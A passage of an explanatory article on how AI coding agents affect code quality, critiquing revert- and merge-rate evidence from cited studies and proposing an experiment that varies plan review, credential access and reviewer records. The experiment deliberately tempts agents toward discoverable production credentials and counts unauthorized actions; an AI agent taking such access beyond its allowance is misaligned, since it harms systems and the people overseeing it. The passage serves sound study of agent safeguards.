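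A constant defect rate is also a generous assumption, because it requires reviewers to catch the same share of defects in half the time. Suppose 10% of changes have a defect before review, and reviewers catch half of those defects in 30 minutes but only 30% in 15 minutes. Before output doubles, 100 changes contain ten defects, and five get through review. Afterwards, 200 changes contain 20 defects, and 14 get through, which is nearly three times as many for twice the output.

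### What flat revert rates can and can't show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. If the company had regularly had to undo agents' changes because they broke the product, that share would probably have risen. The share of pull requests that the company merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

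The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests stays flat. For a developer using AI at the April 2026 level, He and colleagues estimate that reverts rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The revert share therefore fell by about a fifth, even though the company had more reverts to deal with.

Counting reverts also misses most of the ways a team handles a defect. In the login fix, a developer who noticed the mistake would probably change 30 back to 60 in a new pull request, which might not count as a revert, and if nobody noticed, there would be no correction to count. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it can stay high when reviewers become less strict.

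Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Agents may have created more bugs, or developers may have used agents to fix old ones. He et al. found that the author of an AI-written pull request was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that these developers were simply busier. This comparison leaves out fixes by anyone else and bugs that took longer than two weeks to surface.

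Xia and Miller's results show that a study relying on reverts can miss a problem. Agents' lines were reverted at an estimated 1.42 times the rate of human lines, but the interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate could be lower than the human rate or much higher. Bug fixes, which affected many more lines, showed a clear difference between agents and humans.

The revert rates Kraishan found range from 6.1% for Codex to 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for people. These differences are hard to interpret, partly because the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, while more than half of the agents' pull requests in the comparison came from other repositories, where teams may revert more or less often. Kraishan also looked for reverts by searching later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, which could count reverts of other people's changes to that file.

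### An experiment that would separate the failures

To measure how much each failure harms code quality and security, researchers would have to vary each part of the workflow separately. They could give the same agent the same tasks and randomly assign each run one option from every row of this table.

| Part of the workflow | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A developer reads and approves the plan before the first edit | The agent writes a plan, but nobody sees it before the edit |
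| Access | A token for one repository | The same token, plus discoverable credentials for a simulated production system |
| Records | The reviewer sees the diff, assumptions, commands and test results | The reviewer sees only the diff |

This gives eight combinations. The agent should write a plan in all of them, because otherwise the experiment couldn't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of a person reading the plan. The reviewer should be someone who hasn't seen the plan, to keep the records separate from it. Total human time should be the same in every combination. If approving a plan takes five minutes, the team should have five minutes less for code review, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of extra attention.

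The tasks should include the kinds of mistake that ordinary tests miss, such as the outdated login test, orders from guests and the discount rule. Some tasks should also give the agent a reason to look for more access, such as a password that doesn't work.

Each part of the workflow needs its own measure of success. The researchers would judge plans by how many misunderstandings reached the finished code and how much time was spent on rework. They would judge access by the number of unauthorized actions and the damage each one did, and records by how many defects reviewers caught and how many good changes they rejected. Security specialists could then inspect the merged code, and other developers could extend it a few months later to test whether it is easy to maintain.

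The experiment would be large but feasible. If having someone read the plan cut the share of changes with a serious misunderstanding from 20% to 10%, a standard calculation shows that the researchers would need about 200 changes with a reader and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also use these 400 changes to test access and records, with 50 changes for each combination. They would need more if each reviewer handled many changes, because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

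It would take about four times as many changes to detect whether one safeguard alters the effect of another by the same amount. That would still be worth knowing, because a reviewer who sees the agent's assumptions might catch most of the mistakes that a plan would have prevented.
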